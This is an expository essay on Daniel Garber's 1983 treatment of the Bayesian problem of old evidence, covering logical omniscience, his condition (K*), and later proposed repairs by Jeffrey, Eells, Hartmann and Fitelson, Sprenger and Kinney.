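# Daniel Garber's 1983 Paper on Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience

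## Why known evidence is a problem for Bayesians

Bayesian confirmation theory is an account in the philosophy of science of how evidence supports hypotheses. It holds that a rational person believes things to varying degrees, that these degrees obey the laws of probability, and that evidence supports a hypothesis when learning the evidence would make the person more confident of it. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Clark Glymour (1980) objected that scientists often argue for a new theory from facts they have known for decades. Because they cannot learn these facts again, the facts could not support the theory on this account. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Daniel Garber (1983) traced the problem to the Bayesian assumption that a rational agent knows every truth of logic, and tried to do without that assumption.

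### Credences, bets and updating

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is in a statement. P(h) is the credence in a hypothesis h. Bayesians usually infer credences from betting behaviour. If u is the most a person would pay for a wager that returns u + v if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, their credence in the statement is u/(u + v). For example, someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.3 in rain. At that price, the expected gain is 0.3 × 70 cents minus 0.7 × 30 cents, which is zero.

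Suppose a person has credence 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.20 to get back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Credences are coherent if they don't allow a Dutch book or, in Garber's wording, if no series of bets made in accordance with them loses "in every possible state of the world". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that coherent credences must be probabilities, which means, for example, that the credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

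How much this proves about rationality is debatable. Glymour points out that a person can also escape the sure loss by turning down some of the bets, and that nobody will ever offer us bets on many of the things we believe. Garber needs only the claim that coherence is necessary for rational belief.

Coherence governs credences at a single moment. For changes over time, most Bayesians accept conditionalization, the rule that on learning q, a person sets the new credence in each statement p to the old P(p given q), which is P(p & q) divided by P(q). Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Their credence that the next toss lands heads is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the coin does land heads, their credence that it has two heads rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds.

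This leads to the Bayesian test for evidence, on which e confirms h for a given person when P(h given e) is greater than P(h). Heads passes the test because it raises the person's credence in h from a half to two thirds. If a friend then reports the same toss a second time, the person is already certain that it landed heads, so the credence stays at two thirds. That seems right for coins, since the same toss shouldn't count twice.

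### Glymour's argument

Glymour saw that the same arithmetic applies when scientists knew e before anyone thought of h, so that e has never had a chance to count as evidence for h.

1. Since they already know e, P(e) = 1.
2. If e is certain, it is certain on the supposition of h too, so P(e given h) = 1.
3. By Bayes' theorem, P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) / P(e).
4. Putting in the two values gives P(h given e) = P(h) × 1/1 = P(h).

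So e fails the test for any h. Yet, as Glymour observes, scientists often argue from old evidence. Copernicus argued for a sun-centred astronomy from observations that went back millennia. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's second and third laws, which describe how a planet's speed varies along its orbit and how its orbital period depends on its distance from the sun. Both laws were known before Newton published the *Principia*.

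Glymour's third case, the orbit of Mercury, is the one that later writers return to. The orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the sun, the perihelion, moves slowly round the sun as the whole ellipse turns. Newton's theory predicts much of this movement from the pull of the other planets, but astronomers found a small excess that it could not account for. Urbain Le Verrier first computed the excess in the mid-nineteenth century. Around 1890 Simon Newcomb repeated the calculation with better values for the planets' masses and got a substantially higher figure. Both had used only the first terms of an infinite series without proving that the series converged, so the entire anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Eric Doolittle reached almost the same value as Newcomb by a method that did not assume convergence. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new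 theory of gravity, accounts for the excess. Physicists found this enormously persuasive. Glymour conjectures that without this result the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition to measure how far the sun's gravity bends starlight.

Glymour had heard most of the quick replies to the problem. One is that perhaps nobody in 1915 was completely certain of the anomaly. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, remarks that flatly denying certainty would remove the problem, and finds it remarkable that even Richard Jeffrey, who had devised a rule for updating on uncertain evidence, did not dismiss it that way. But there is a good reason not to. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in general relativity and 0.99 in the anomaly, and that the theory entails the anomaly. Then P(h given e) is 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202. Strictly speaking, this is confirmation, but an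 increase of about 0.002 seems too small to persuade anyone to mount an expedition.

Another quick reply is that no theory entails the exact figure an astronomer measures. Glymour agrees, but points out that a theory may well entail that the figure lies within a certain interval, which is all people believed anyway. One might also reply that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every possible theory in advance and so would never meet a new one. But Bayesians want to explain scientific reasoning by treating good scientists as approximately ideal Bayesians, and good scientists do use known evidence to support new theories, which doesn't fit that account.

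### Two problems in one

Garber, who credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with spotting the ambiguity, argued that Glymour had treated two problems as one. In the historical problem, a Bayesian has to explain how thinking about Mercury's orbit in 1915 could raise Einstein's confidence in general relativity when he already knew the relevant facts about the orbit. The ahistorical problem applies to everyone since then, such as a physicist who learned the theory years ago. Being reminded of Mercury's orbit doesn't make the physicist more confident in the theory, but the physicist still correctly calls the orbit good evidence for it. If evidence is whatever would raise one's confidence, it is unclear what the physicist can mean.

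The ahistorical problem covers more cases than Glymour's examples. The deflection of starlight was a new finding in 1919, years after the theory, but physicists are now as sure of it as they are of Mercury's orbit, so today it fails the Bayesian test too. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Ellery Eells separates such cases from those in which e came before h. His simple answer for them is that e is evidence for h, for a given person, if learning e at some time in the past raised that person's confidence in h.

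Eells acknowledges the peculiar consequence that two people with the same starting credences and the same total evidence can disagree about whether e supports h because they learned the evidence in a different order. Let P(h) be 0.5, and suppose it would be 0.7 given e, 0.9 given some other finding f, and 0.8 given both. For someone who learns e first, the credence in h rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so e counts in favour of h. For someone who learns f first, it rises to 0.9, and learning e then lowers it to 0.8, so e counts against h. Eells half accepts this, but also gives an alternative, suggested by Skyrms, on which order makes no difference. It compares the credence in h on all the evidence with what it would be on all the evidence except e. In the example, that means comparing 0.8 with 0.9, so e counts against h for both people.

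None of this helps directly with Mercury, because Einstein already knew the fact when he developed the theory. For such cases, Eells's answer therefore depends on first solving the historical problem. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, sees a gap here, because the usual solutions to the historical problem say that discovering that h entails e is what raises confidence in h. If they are right, e itself never raised anyone's confidence in h, so it still isn't evidence by Eells's definition.

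### What if nobody had known?

Garber's own answer to the ahistorical problem is counterfactual. When we call Mercury's orbit evidence for general relativity, we mean that if we hadn't known about it, learning of it would have made us more confident in the theory. We reason this way about coins without noticing. If three tosses give two heads and a tail, we judge whether the coin is fair by using the probability that result had before the tosses, rather than its present probability, which is 1.

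With Mercury there is no such obvious "before". Belief in the anomaly built up over sixty years and, as Glymour says of such cases, may have risen and fallen during that time. It is also unclear what else would have been different if astronomers had not known of the anomaly. Van Fraassen argues that they could have missed it only if the science of the previous century had gone quite differently, and he doubts that we can say how physicists with that history would have received Einstein. Eells adds that in some cases nobody would have thought of h at all without e, and that some people would surely have died, and so have no credences now, if they had not known some e.

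Making up a value for P(e) can also lead to incoherent credences. For example, someone might calculate P(e) using only the existing theories. Suppose there is one older rival, with credence 0.5, on which e has probability 0.2. That gives P(e) = 0.1. Let the new theory have credence 0.05 and entail e. Conditionalizing on e then gives the rival a credence of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the new theory 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The two theories are incompatible, so their credences should total at most 1, but they add up to 1.5. Glymour proves a general result that covers this case.

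Colin Howson, who maintains that the whole problem has a straightforward classical solution, would subtract e from the person's background knowledge and ask how learning it would change their beliefs. But if the person still believes p, and that p implies e, then e still follows from what they believe, a difficulty that Sprenger credits to Charles Chihara. Garber admitted that there were details to settle and assumed that some version of the strategy would work. That looks optimistic, though the idea at least suits the ahistorical problem. When we call something good evidence long after it has changed any minds, we plausibly mean something about how it would affect a person who didn't already know it.

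The counterfactual approach doesn't solve the historical problem, even if all its details can be worked out. Einstein already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and his confidence in his theory still rose. An account of how he would have responded if he had never heard of the anomaly doesn't explain that rise. If his credence in the theory went from, say, 0.4 to 0.7 in 1915, a Bayesian has to explain the change by something he learned that year.

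### Knowing all of logic

An obvious explanation for Einstein's increased confidence in general relativity is that he learned what it implied about Mercury. But the standard Bayesian agent cannot learn this. Coherence is defined over "every possible state of the world", so a coherent agent is already certain of any logical implication, which holds in all of them.

Nobody has worked out the digit in the 10^100th decimal place of π, so a sensible person would presumably have credence 0.1 that it is a 7, and the same credence for each of the other nine digits. But mathematical truths are the same in every possible state of the world. If the digit is a 7, someone with credence 0.1 will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar on 7, and so will lose 90 cents in every possible state. If the digit is anything else, the same person will buy that ticket for 10 cents and lose the 10 cents in every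 possible state. Either way the credence is incoherent. The only coherent position is to be certain of the right digit, even though nobody can calculate it.

Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It covers every theorem and every statement of the form h ⊢ e, meaning that a hypothesis h logically entails the evidence e. Eells points out that the agent must also notice every logical incompatibility, because the axioms require the credence in "A or B" to equal the sum of the credences in A and B whenever the two are logically incompatible.

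The Dutch book argument may not support so much. To exploit the person with the 0.1 credence, a bettor has to know the digit or guess correctly which side of the bet to take. Van Fraassen holds that losing such a bet does not show that someone is irrational if they could not have known better. He also notes that the textbook argument concerns a language with little more than "and", "or" and "not", in which the only necessary truths are tautologies such as "it will rain or it won't", and requiring certainty about those is a much weaker demand.

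Doubts of this kind are older than Glymour's problem. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had proposed in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) that coherence should be relative to what a person knows of logic. He later wrote of "evolving" probabilities, which a person may revise on learning a logical truth. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, made the complaint again in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Garber repeats it, arguing that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, though the standard theory treats only the first as irrational.

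Hacking's remedy, like Good's, was to tie coherence to the person's own knowledge. A set of bets then counts against someone only if it loses in every state of the world that their knowledge leaves open. For a person who has not calculated the digit of π, ten states are open, one for each digit, and a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent. A credence of 0.2 in each is still incoherent, because the person would pay $2 for ten tickets, one for each digit, and can tell without calculating the digit that exactly one ticket will pay $1. Once the person works out the digit, only one state remains open, and coherence requires a credence of 1 in that digit and 0 in the others.

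Garber thought this was right in spirit but gave up too much. If a bet can be foolish only because of what the person knows, then the rule for adding the credences of A and B applies only to people who have noticed that A and B are incompatible, and little of the mathematics of probability can be relied on. It also builds knowledge, which philosophers have never agreed about, into a theory that had needed only degrees of belief. Garber wanted an agent who could be unsure whether h ⊢ e and still be coherent at every moment.

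## Garber's answer: updating on a discovered entailment

Garber begins with a kind of case in which Glymour's conclusion is right. Suppose an astronomer builds a theory to yield the known figure for Mercury's orbit. The astronomer shouldn't become more confident in it when it yields that figure, having known from the start that it would. The puzzling cases, including Einstein's, are those in which someone devises h without e in mind and only later finds that h entails e. Howson (2017) recounts in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit in constructing general relativity, and that he wrote of having heart palpitations when he discovered that the theory accounted for it.

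Garber argues that in such cases confidence in h rises because of the discovery that h ⊢ e, not because of e itself. A logically omniscient agent never makes such a discovery. The agent's first credence in h already takes account of all the old evidence that h entails, just as the astronomer's did. So Glymour's arithmetic is correct for omniscient agents, but it is a mistake to apply it to scientists. Most Bayesians had accepted omniscience as a harmless idealization. They thought it left mathematical reasoning out of the theory but did not affect the theory's account of learning from experience. If Garber is right, it affects that account too, since scientists have to work out how their evidence bears on a theory.

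### Two ways to learn a logical truth

Suppose an agent is unsure whether h entails e (h ⊢ e) and then finds a proof that it does. Garber compares two rules for changing the agent's other credences. In the evolving probability model, which he found in scattered remarks by I. J. Good, the agent sets P(e given h) to 1 and then adjusts the other credences until they are all as coherent as the agent can make them. In the conditionalization model, the agent conditionalizes on h ⊢ e, as on any other new information. As far as Garber knew, nobody had proposed this second model before. Howson thinks Good's model contributed to Garber's diagnosis, but Garber rejects that model for three reasons.

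One limitation is that the model does not determine how the agent's confidence in h changes. Let P(h) be 0.4 and P(h & e) be 0.3, so that P(e given h) is 0.75. To raise this to 1, the agent must make P(h) and P(h & e) equal. The agent could lower P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h & e) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. Confidence in h can therefore fall, stay the same or rise. Garber suspects that in real cases the outcome depends on how strongly the agent already believed that h ⊢ e, a factor the model ignores.

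He also objects that the agent would learn logical truths by one rule and empirical truths by another, although removing that difference was part of the point. The agent could use the looser rule for both, but then even learning an experimental result would not determine its other credences.

The third objection is the most serious. If e is old evidence, then P(e) = 1, so P(e given h) is already 1. An agent following Good's rule has nothing to change, so Einstein's discovery about Mercury would have had no effect on his confidence in general relativity.

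Conditionalization gives every statement a definite new credence and works the same way for logical and empirical truths. But it does not help if a coherent agent must already be certain whether h ⊢ e. Garber therefore had to allow a coherent agent to be uncertain about entailments.

### The robot and the calculator

Garber keeps the usual definition of coherence and asks what counts as a "possible state of the world". In what he calls global Bayesianism, the aim is to design a scientific robot that takes in all our evidence and produces the right credences. The robot needs an ideal language that can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. The possible states are the maximal consistent sets of sentences in that language. If h entails e, the entailment holds in every possible state, so the robot has to be certain of it.

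Garber doubts that there could be such a language, and points out that working statisticians don't use one. They consider only the few hypotheses and observations that matter to their problem. He calls this approach local Bayesianism and compares it to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to one problem, along with a credence in each. The calculator treats these sentences as atoms, which can be true or false but have no internal structure that it can register. The scientist still knows what the sentences mean, and uses this to choose the initial credences and to judge when an observation has come out true. A scientist who thinks of a new theory can add it to the list with whatever credence seems right.

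For Einstein's problem, the list would be "h", "e" and "h ⊢ e". Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible states. Coherence requires certainty about anything true in all eight, such as "h or not-h". But "h ⊢ e" is true in only four, so a bet against it wins in the other four, and any credence in it from 0 to 1 is coherent. In *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022) describe the device as replacing each entailment with a dummy symbol, which makes the entailment "invisible" to the Bayesian machinery.

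A person who bets against a true entailment still loses, but Garber's point is that the loss was not certain given the states on the person's list. Unlike Hacking's possibilities, these states depend only on which sentences are in the calculator, and the ordinary laws of probability hold for all those sentences.

Eells objects that Garber draws the line in the wrong place between what an agent must know and what an agent may doubt. The agent has to be certain of every tautology built from the atoms, even one too long for anybody to check, but may doubt a sentence as simple as "everything red is red". The logic of that sentence depends on the word "everything", so Garber's system treats the whole sentence as an atom. Eells would draw the line according to how complex a logical fact is, but he does not supply a measure of complexity. Nappo and colleagues report that there is still no agreed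 solution to the problem of logical omniscience. Eells's objection seems right if Garber's agent is meant to represent a scientist. It is less damaging to Garber's narrower claim that someone can be coherent, in his sense, while doubting that h ⊢ e.

### The language L* and condition (K*)

Garber then extends the idea from three sentences to infinitely many. He starts with a language L, which contains infinitely many atomic sentences and everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The larger language L* adds a new atomic sentence "A ⊢ B" for every pair of sentences A and B in L, along with everything that can be built from the old and new atomic sentences in the same way. A and B must come from L, so L* has no sentences about what entails an entailment.

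So far "A ⊢ B" is only a label. An agent could coherently be certain of A and of A ⊢ B, and also certain that B is false. To make the label behave more like "entails", Garber adds a condition:

(K*) P(A & B & A ⊢ B) = P(A & A ⊢ B)

In words, the agent gives zero credence to the possibility that A and A ⊢ B are both true while B is false. This is a probabilistic version of modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "A implies B". For h and e, it rules out the one state of the eight in which h and h ⊢ e are true and e is false.

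Garber's first theorem, T1, lists what follows from (K*). An agent who is certain that A ⊢ B must be certain that if A is true, B is true. Given that A ⊢ B and that B is false, the agent must be certain that A is false. If A implies two sentences that contradict each other, the agent must be certain that A is false. If both A and not-A imply B, the agent must be certain of B.

(K*) does not bring back logical omniscience. By T2, at least one probability function on L* satisfies (K*) and gives every sentence of the form A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction, when the value must be 0. To prove this, Garber gives A ⊢ B the same probability as some sentence incompatible with A, such as not-A. Then A and A ⊢ B are never true together, and both sides of (K*) are 0. An agent with these credences who learned that h ⊢ e would conclude that h was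 false, so T2 shows that an agent may be uncertain about entailments, but not that discovering one can support a theory. Among the sentences of L, the function used in the proof also gives probability 1 only to tautologies, so it cannot represent old evidence.

Let A be "it is raining and windy" and B be "it is raining". Under T2, the agent must be certain of the tautology "if A, then B" but, oddly, may still doubt that A ⊢ B. Garber replies that being certain that a sentence is true differs from being certain that it is logically valid. He would accept a rule that the agent recognizes tautologies of L as valid, since the entailments that matter in science are rarely so simple. But he warns against the stronger rule that anyone certain of "if A, then B" must be certain that A ⊢ B. Someone who already knows e is certain of "if h, then e" for every h, so the stronger rule would require them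 to be certain that every hypothesis entails e.

### What happens to the credence in h

Garber's third theorem, T3, deals with old evidence directly. For any credences strictly between 0 and 1 in h and in h ⊢ e, there are infinitely many probability functions that satisfy (K*), assign these credences, make e certain, and give P(h | h ⊢ e) > P(h). The theorem excludes only cases in which e is a contradiction, h truth-functionally contradicts e, or e truth-functionally entails h.

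In Garber's example, P(e) = 1, P(h) = 0.4 and P(h ⊢ e) = 0.4. Since e is certain, only four of the eight states have nonzero probability. He assigns 0.3 to the state in which h and h ⊢ e are both true, and this fixes the other three. The table compares his choice with two others that leave P(h) and P(h ⊢ e) unchanged.

| | Garber's example | Joint probability 0.16 | Joint probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
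| h true, h ⊢ e true | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| h true, h ⊢ e false | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| h false, h ⊢ e true | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| h false, h ⊢ e false | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| P(h) before the discovery | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(h) after the discovery | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the agent learns that h ⊢ e, the agent rules out the states in which h does not entail e. In Garber's example, the remaining states have probabilities of 0.3 (where h is true) and 0.1 (where h is false), so the credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This is the kind of increase that Glymour had said a Bayesian could not explain. But if the joint probability of h and h ⊢ e is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same discovery lowers the credence in h to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and if it is 0.16, the credence stays the same. The joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the final credence can be anything from 0 to 1.

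T3 therefore proves only that the probability of h can rise. Garber says in a note that the same construction also yields functions on which it falls or stays the same. Eells criticizes Garber for giving no argument that a scientist's credences should follow a function on which h's probability rises, and Howson calls Garber's attempt only partly successful.

This looks a little like Garber's own complaint that confidence in h could go up or down in Good's model. But in Garber's model, the agent's earlier credences determine whether it rises or falls. Bayesians already accept that ordinary evidence may support a theory for one person and count against it for another. Still, physicists in general found the Mercury result persuasive, and T3 gives no reason to expect this.

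### What Garber left open

(K*) does not help to explain the rise either. If e is certain, adding e to any statement leaves its probability unchanged, so P(h & e & h ⊢ e) equals P(h & h ⊢ e). For h and e, (K*) therefore holds automatically in exactly the cases Garber wants to explain. All three columns of the table satisfy it, and they would still satisfy it if "h ⊢ e" were replaced by "it is raining in Lisbon". The condition still restricts other sentences. For instance, the agent must give no credence to "h is true and h ⊢ not-e". This restriction matters in later attempts to derive the rise.

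Even when e is uncertain, (K*) is a weak condition. Garber notes that it also holds if "A ⊢ B" means simply "A and B". On that reading, someone who already knew e could learn "h ⊢ e" only by learning that h was true, and their credence in h would rise to 1. Van Fraassen takes this to show that Garber hasn't yet identified what the scientist learns as an entailment. Garber mentions stronger conditions he could add, such as requiring the credence in A ⊢ C to be at least as high as the credence that A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C are both true. But he warns that each one leaves the agent less freedom and moves the agent closer to logical omniscience.

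Garber says that learning that h ⊢ e raises confidence in h if and only if P(h ⊢ e given h) is greater than P(h ⊢ e given not-h). The agent must think h more likely to entail e if h is true than if it is false. In his example, the first probability is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the second is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so confidence in h rises. If the joint probability of h and h ⊢ e is 0.1 instead, they are 0.25 and 0.5, and confidence in h falls.

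It is harder to say when an agent should have credences like those in the example. If h is a hypothesis in biology and e is Kepler's laws, there seems to be no reason to think that h's truth would make it more likely to entail e. Garber writes that he found it "impossible to specify in any illuminating way" the circumstances in which one should always expect the inequality to hold. This is a large gap, because the inequality is equivalent to the rise in credence.

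Someone would also have to check the historical cases, showing for each one that the scientist was at first unsure whether h ⊢ e, had credences of the right kind, and became more confident in h because of discovering the entailment. Garber expected the details to work out, though he called this "just an intuition". When he presented the paper in Minnesota, Glymour suggested that the facts about Einstein did fit.

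Glymour nevertheless thought that Garber was addressing the less interesting part of the problem. He agreed that scientists discover a structural connection between theory and evidence, but he wanted to know what the connection was and regarded the change in credence as a side effect. His own proposal was bootstrap confirmation, in which a scientist uses a background theory T to calculate the quantities in h from the data, and the data confirm h relative to T if the results fit h and could have failed to. Garber replies in a postscript that such connections are too easy to find. Given an equation from physics and some figures from a sociological study, one can always invent a T that converts those figures, and no others, into numbers that satisfy the equation. He suggests that an agent should instead conditionalize on the statement "e bootstrap-confirms h relative to T", which might greatly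 raise confidence in h if T is a respected theory and not raise it at all if T was invented to fit the figures. Van Fraassen objects that bootstrap confirmation doesn't obey modus ponens, since a gas law can be true, and certain readings of pressure, volume and temperature can confirm it, without the law implying that anyone would get those readings. But Garber needs (K*) only when "⊢" means implication, and a coherent agent can be unsure of an atomic sentence whatever it means. A more serious difficulty is that the agent's initial credences are again unrestricted, so a physicist who was impressed by the sociological figures would still be coherent.

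## Repairs and rejections

Garber proved that discovering an entailment can raise confidence in a theory, but gave no general reason why it should. Richard Jeffrey tried to give one in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), which appeared in the same volume as Garber's paper. Ilkka Niiniluoto made much the same point as Garber, in less formal detail, in *Novel Facts and Bayesianism* (1983).

### Can the rise be derived?

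In a simplified version that Eells gives, Jeffrey's argument needs four assumptions:

1. The agent is certain of e and gives h a credence above zero.
2. The agent is unsure whether h entails e and unsure whether h entails not-e, but is certain that it doesn't entail both.
3. Learning that h entails one or the other, without learning which, would not lower the agent's credence in h.
4. Garber's condition (K*) holds.

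Since e is certain, (K*) means that an agent who learned that h entails not-e would have to lower their credence in h to zero. Suppose the agent learns only that either h entails e or h entails not-e. The new credence in h is then a weighted average of P(h | h ⊢ e) and zero, the credence if h entails not-e. That average must be lower than P(h | h ⊢ e). By assumption 3 it is at least as high as P(h), so P(h | h ⊢ e) is greater than P(h).

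For example, suppose that P(h) is 0.4, P(h ⊢ e) is 0.3 and P(h ⊢ not-e) is 0.1, and that learning that h entails one or the other would leave the credence in h at 0.4. The probability that h is true and entails one or the other is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and all of it belongs to the case where h entails e. Discovering that h ⊢ e therefore raises the credence in h from 0.4 to 0.16/0.3, or about 0.53.

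Assumption 3 is the controversial one. Jeffrey defended it with the example of Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation would have consequences for the tides before he knew what they were. Sprenger replies that this gave Newton a good reason to work on the theory, but not to think it true. A theory that makes more predictions has more ways of being wrong. The assumption also excludes many theories that were already probable. If the agent thinks h equally likely to entail e and not-e, then learning that h ⊢ e must at least double the credence in h, which is impossible if that credence starts at 0.6. Eells suspects that the assumption will mostly hold when someone designed h to explain e, and in those cases e shouldn't support h anyway.

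Confidence can also rise without assumption 3. Eells imagines an investigator who expects Einstein's equations to have precise consequences for Mercury but doubts that these will match the observations. Let P(h) again be 0.4, but let P(h ⊢ e) be 0.1, P(h ⊢ not-e) be 0.3, and the joint probability of h and h ⊢ e be 0.08. Learning that h has some definite consequence for the orbit would lower the investigator's credence in h to 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, but learning that h entails e would raise it to 0.08/0.1 = 0.8.

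John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) offers a replacement that covers this investigator. It assumes that the agent would be more confident in h on learning that h ⊢ e than on learning that h entails neither e nor not-e. Sprenger objects that this nearly assumes what it is supposed to prove, and he seems to be right. P(h) is a weighted average of the agent's credence in h over three cases, in which h entails e, not-e or neither. (K*) sets the credence to zero if h entails not-e, so if the credence is higher when h entails e than when it entails neither, it must be above the average when h entails e. Jeffrey had also suggested assuming that the scientist is certain from the start that h entails either e or not-e. Earman rejects this on historical grounds, since Einstein admitted in his paper on Mercury that he had not proved his solution of the equations to be the only one.

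Eells doubts that any general derivation exists. He cites Jeffrey's example of a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value for the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. This discovery should make us less confident in the theory, because a theory of acupuncture with that implication probably implies everything and so contradicts itself. Whether a discovered entailment supports a theory depends on what the theory and the evidence are about, and on what else the scientist believes. Bayesians already accept this about ordinary evidence, and don't expect to prove from general principles that e raises the probability of h in each case. This comparison with ordinary evidence seems the best defence of the gap Garber left.

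Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, start from comparisons that are easier to judge. They replace "h ⊢ e" with X, the statement that h adequately explains e, and add Y, the statement that h's best rival does. For an agent who knows e, they assume:

1. P(h | X & not-Y) > P(h | not-X & not-Y)
2. P(h | X & not-Y) > P(h | not-X & Y)
3. P(h | X & Y) > P(h | not-X & Y)
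4. P(h | X & Y) ≥ P(h | not-X & not-Y)

The table gives credences in h that satisfy all four.

| | Rival explains e | Rival doesn't explain e |
|---|---|---|
| h explains e | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| h doesn't explain e | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The constraints make both numbers in the top row higher than both numbers in the bottom row, except that they allow a tie between the two cells that contain 0.5. P(h | X) is a weighted average of the top row and P(h | not-X) is a weighted average of the bottom row, so P(h | X) is higher as long as the agent gives all four combinations some credence. If the agent thinks them equally likely, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, and learning X raises the credence in h from 0.5 to 0.65.

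Constraints 1 and 3 already assume that explaining e favours h for someone who knows whether the rival explains it. The other two ensure that h still has this advantage when the agent doesn't know. So Hartmann and Fitelson also assume something fairly close to their conclusion, but they don't need (K*), and they allow h to explain e without entailing it. Eva and Hartmann later argued, in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019), that known evidence supports a hypothesis when we become more confident that the hypothesis is the only way to account for it.

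Sprenger's own solution uses the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know the record of observations, so that e can be uncertain. He assumes that e is certain if h is true and entails it. He also assumes that if h is false, then what it entails has no bearing on e. Suppose we know that Steven has cancelled his ski trip, and he mentions that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. This shouldn't change our credence that he will buy one. The last condition is an upper limit on the probability of e if h is true but doesn't entail e:

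P(e | h & not-(h ⊢ e)) < (odds of h ⊢ e given h) / (odds of h ⊢ e given not-h)

The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. If h is equally likely to entail e whether or not h is true, the right-hand side is 1, and the condition only requires e to be less than certain when h is true but doesn't entail e.

Suppose the imagined scientist has credence 0.2 in h and, whether or not h is true, credence 0.3 in h ⊢ e. Let e have probability 1 if h is true and entails it, and 0.1 otherwise. Learning e alone raises the credence in h to 0.48, and then learning that h ⊢ e raises it to 0.71. Given e, the probability that h ⊢ e rises to 0.81 if h is true but stays at 0.3 if h is false. Garber could not explain this inequality. In Sprenger's model it arises because e would have been unlikely unless h were true and entailed it.

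In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2017) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but denies that either 2015 proposal extends it to explanations that only make e probable. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and then discover that smoking explains lung cancer. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, Kinney says, those frequencies settle how confident they should be that the patient smokes, and the explanation adds nothing. If they have only just learned the frequencies, they have new evidence, and the problem of old evidence doesn't arise.

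In the remaining cases there are no frequencies. Suppose two chemicals are stored together for the first and only time, the warehouse catches fire, and chemists later devise a theory on which a fire was likely. Kinney argues that we then have no reason to accept constraint 1, because it requires that the theory be more likely to explain the fire if the theory is true than if it is false. Fitelson suggested to him that X could instead mean that h is predictively accurate. For example, scientists might find that a theory they developed independently implies the line that best fits an old set of data. Kinney replies that this is also an entailment, so Garber's model already covers it.

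Kinney makes a similar objection to Sprenger. False theories can be explanatory, as when economists use a model in which customers live along a line to explain why shops cluster. If h's truth has no bearing on whether it explains e, Sprenger's last condition requires e to be more probable when h is true and explains it than when h is true but doesn't explain it. Kinney thinks that known frequencies rule this out too. His argument is weaker here, because doctors can have all the patient records without having worked out what they imply. If they then learn that h makes e probable, they have a reason to expect e if h is true. None of this affects the Mercury case, where the relation is an entailment.

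### Can a coherent agent doubt an entailment?

These derivations are of little use if treating an entailment as an atom is not a sensible way to represent doubt about it. Eells accepts Garber's general strategy, but besides his complaint about long tautologies, he objects that the same logical relation can be certain in one place and doubtful in another. Suppose the calculator lists p and q as atoms. The agent must then be certain that "p and q" implies p. But let h be "r and s" and e be "r", and enter each as a single atom. The agent may then doubt that h ⊢ e, although the relation is the same. Eells asks why someone who sees the connection in the first case should miss it in the second, particularly when the sentences are complicated.

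Garber can reply that his rules permit this doubt but don't require it. A scientist who sees that "r and s" implies "r" will assign the corresponding h ⊢ e a credence of 1 from the start. Eells also thinks that Hacking's alternative, which judges bets by what the agent knows, demands too little, because it counts an agent with inconsistent credences as rational until the agent notices the inconsistency.

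Van Fraassen doubts that Garber's atomic sentence "h ⊢ e" expresses an entailment. He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that a scientist whose confidence rose must have conditionalized on something, and who calls that something "h ⊢ e". The name doesn't tell us what the missing evidence is. Van Fraassen argues that to do better, Garber needs a rule of conditional proof as well as modus ponens. Under this rule, someone who can infer B whenever they suppose A may conclude that A ⊢ B.

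In terms of credences, he requires the agent to be certain that A ⊢ B if (K*)'s pattern for A and B, with any further statement added, holds in every credence function in some suitable class. The natural class contains the credence functions the agent could reach by learning more. But conditionalization never raises a probability of zero, so if e is certain, it stays certain in all of these functions. The agent must then already be certain that every hypothesis entails e, and Einstein could not have discovered that his theory did.

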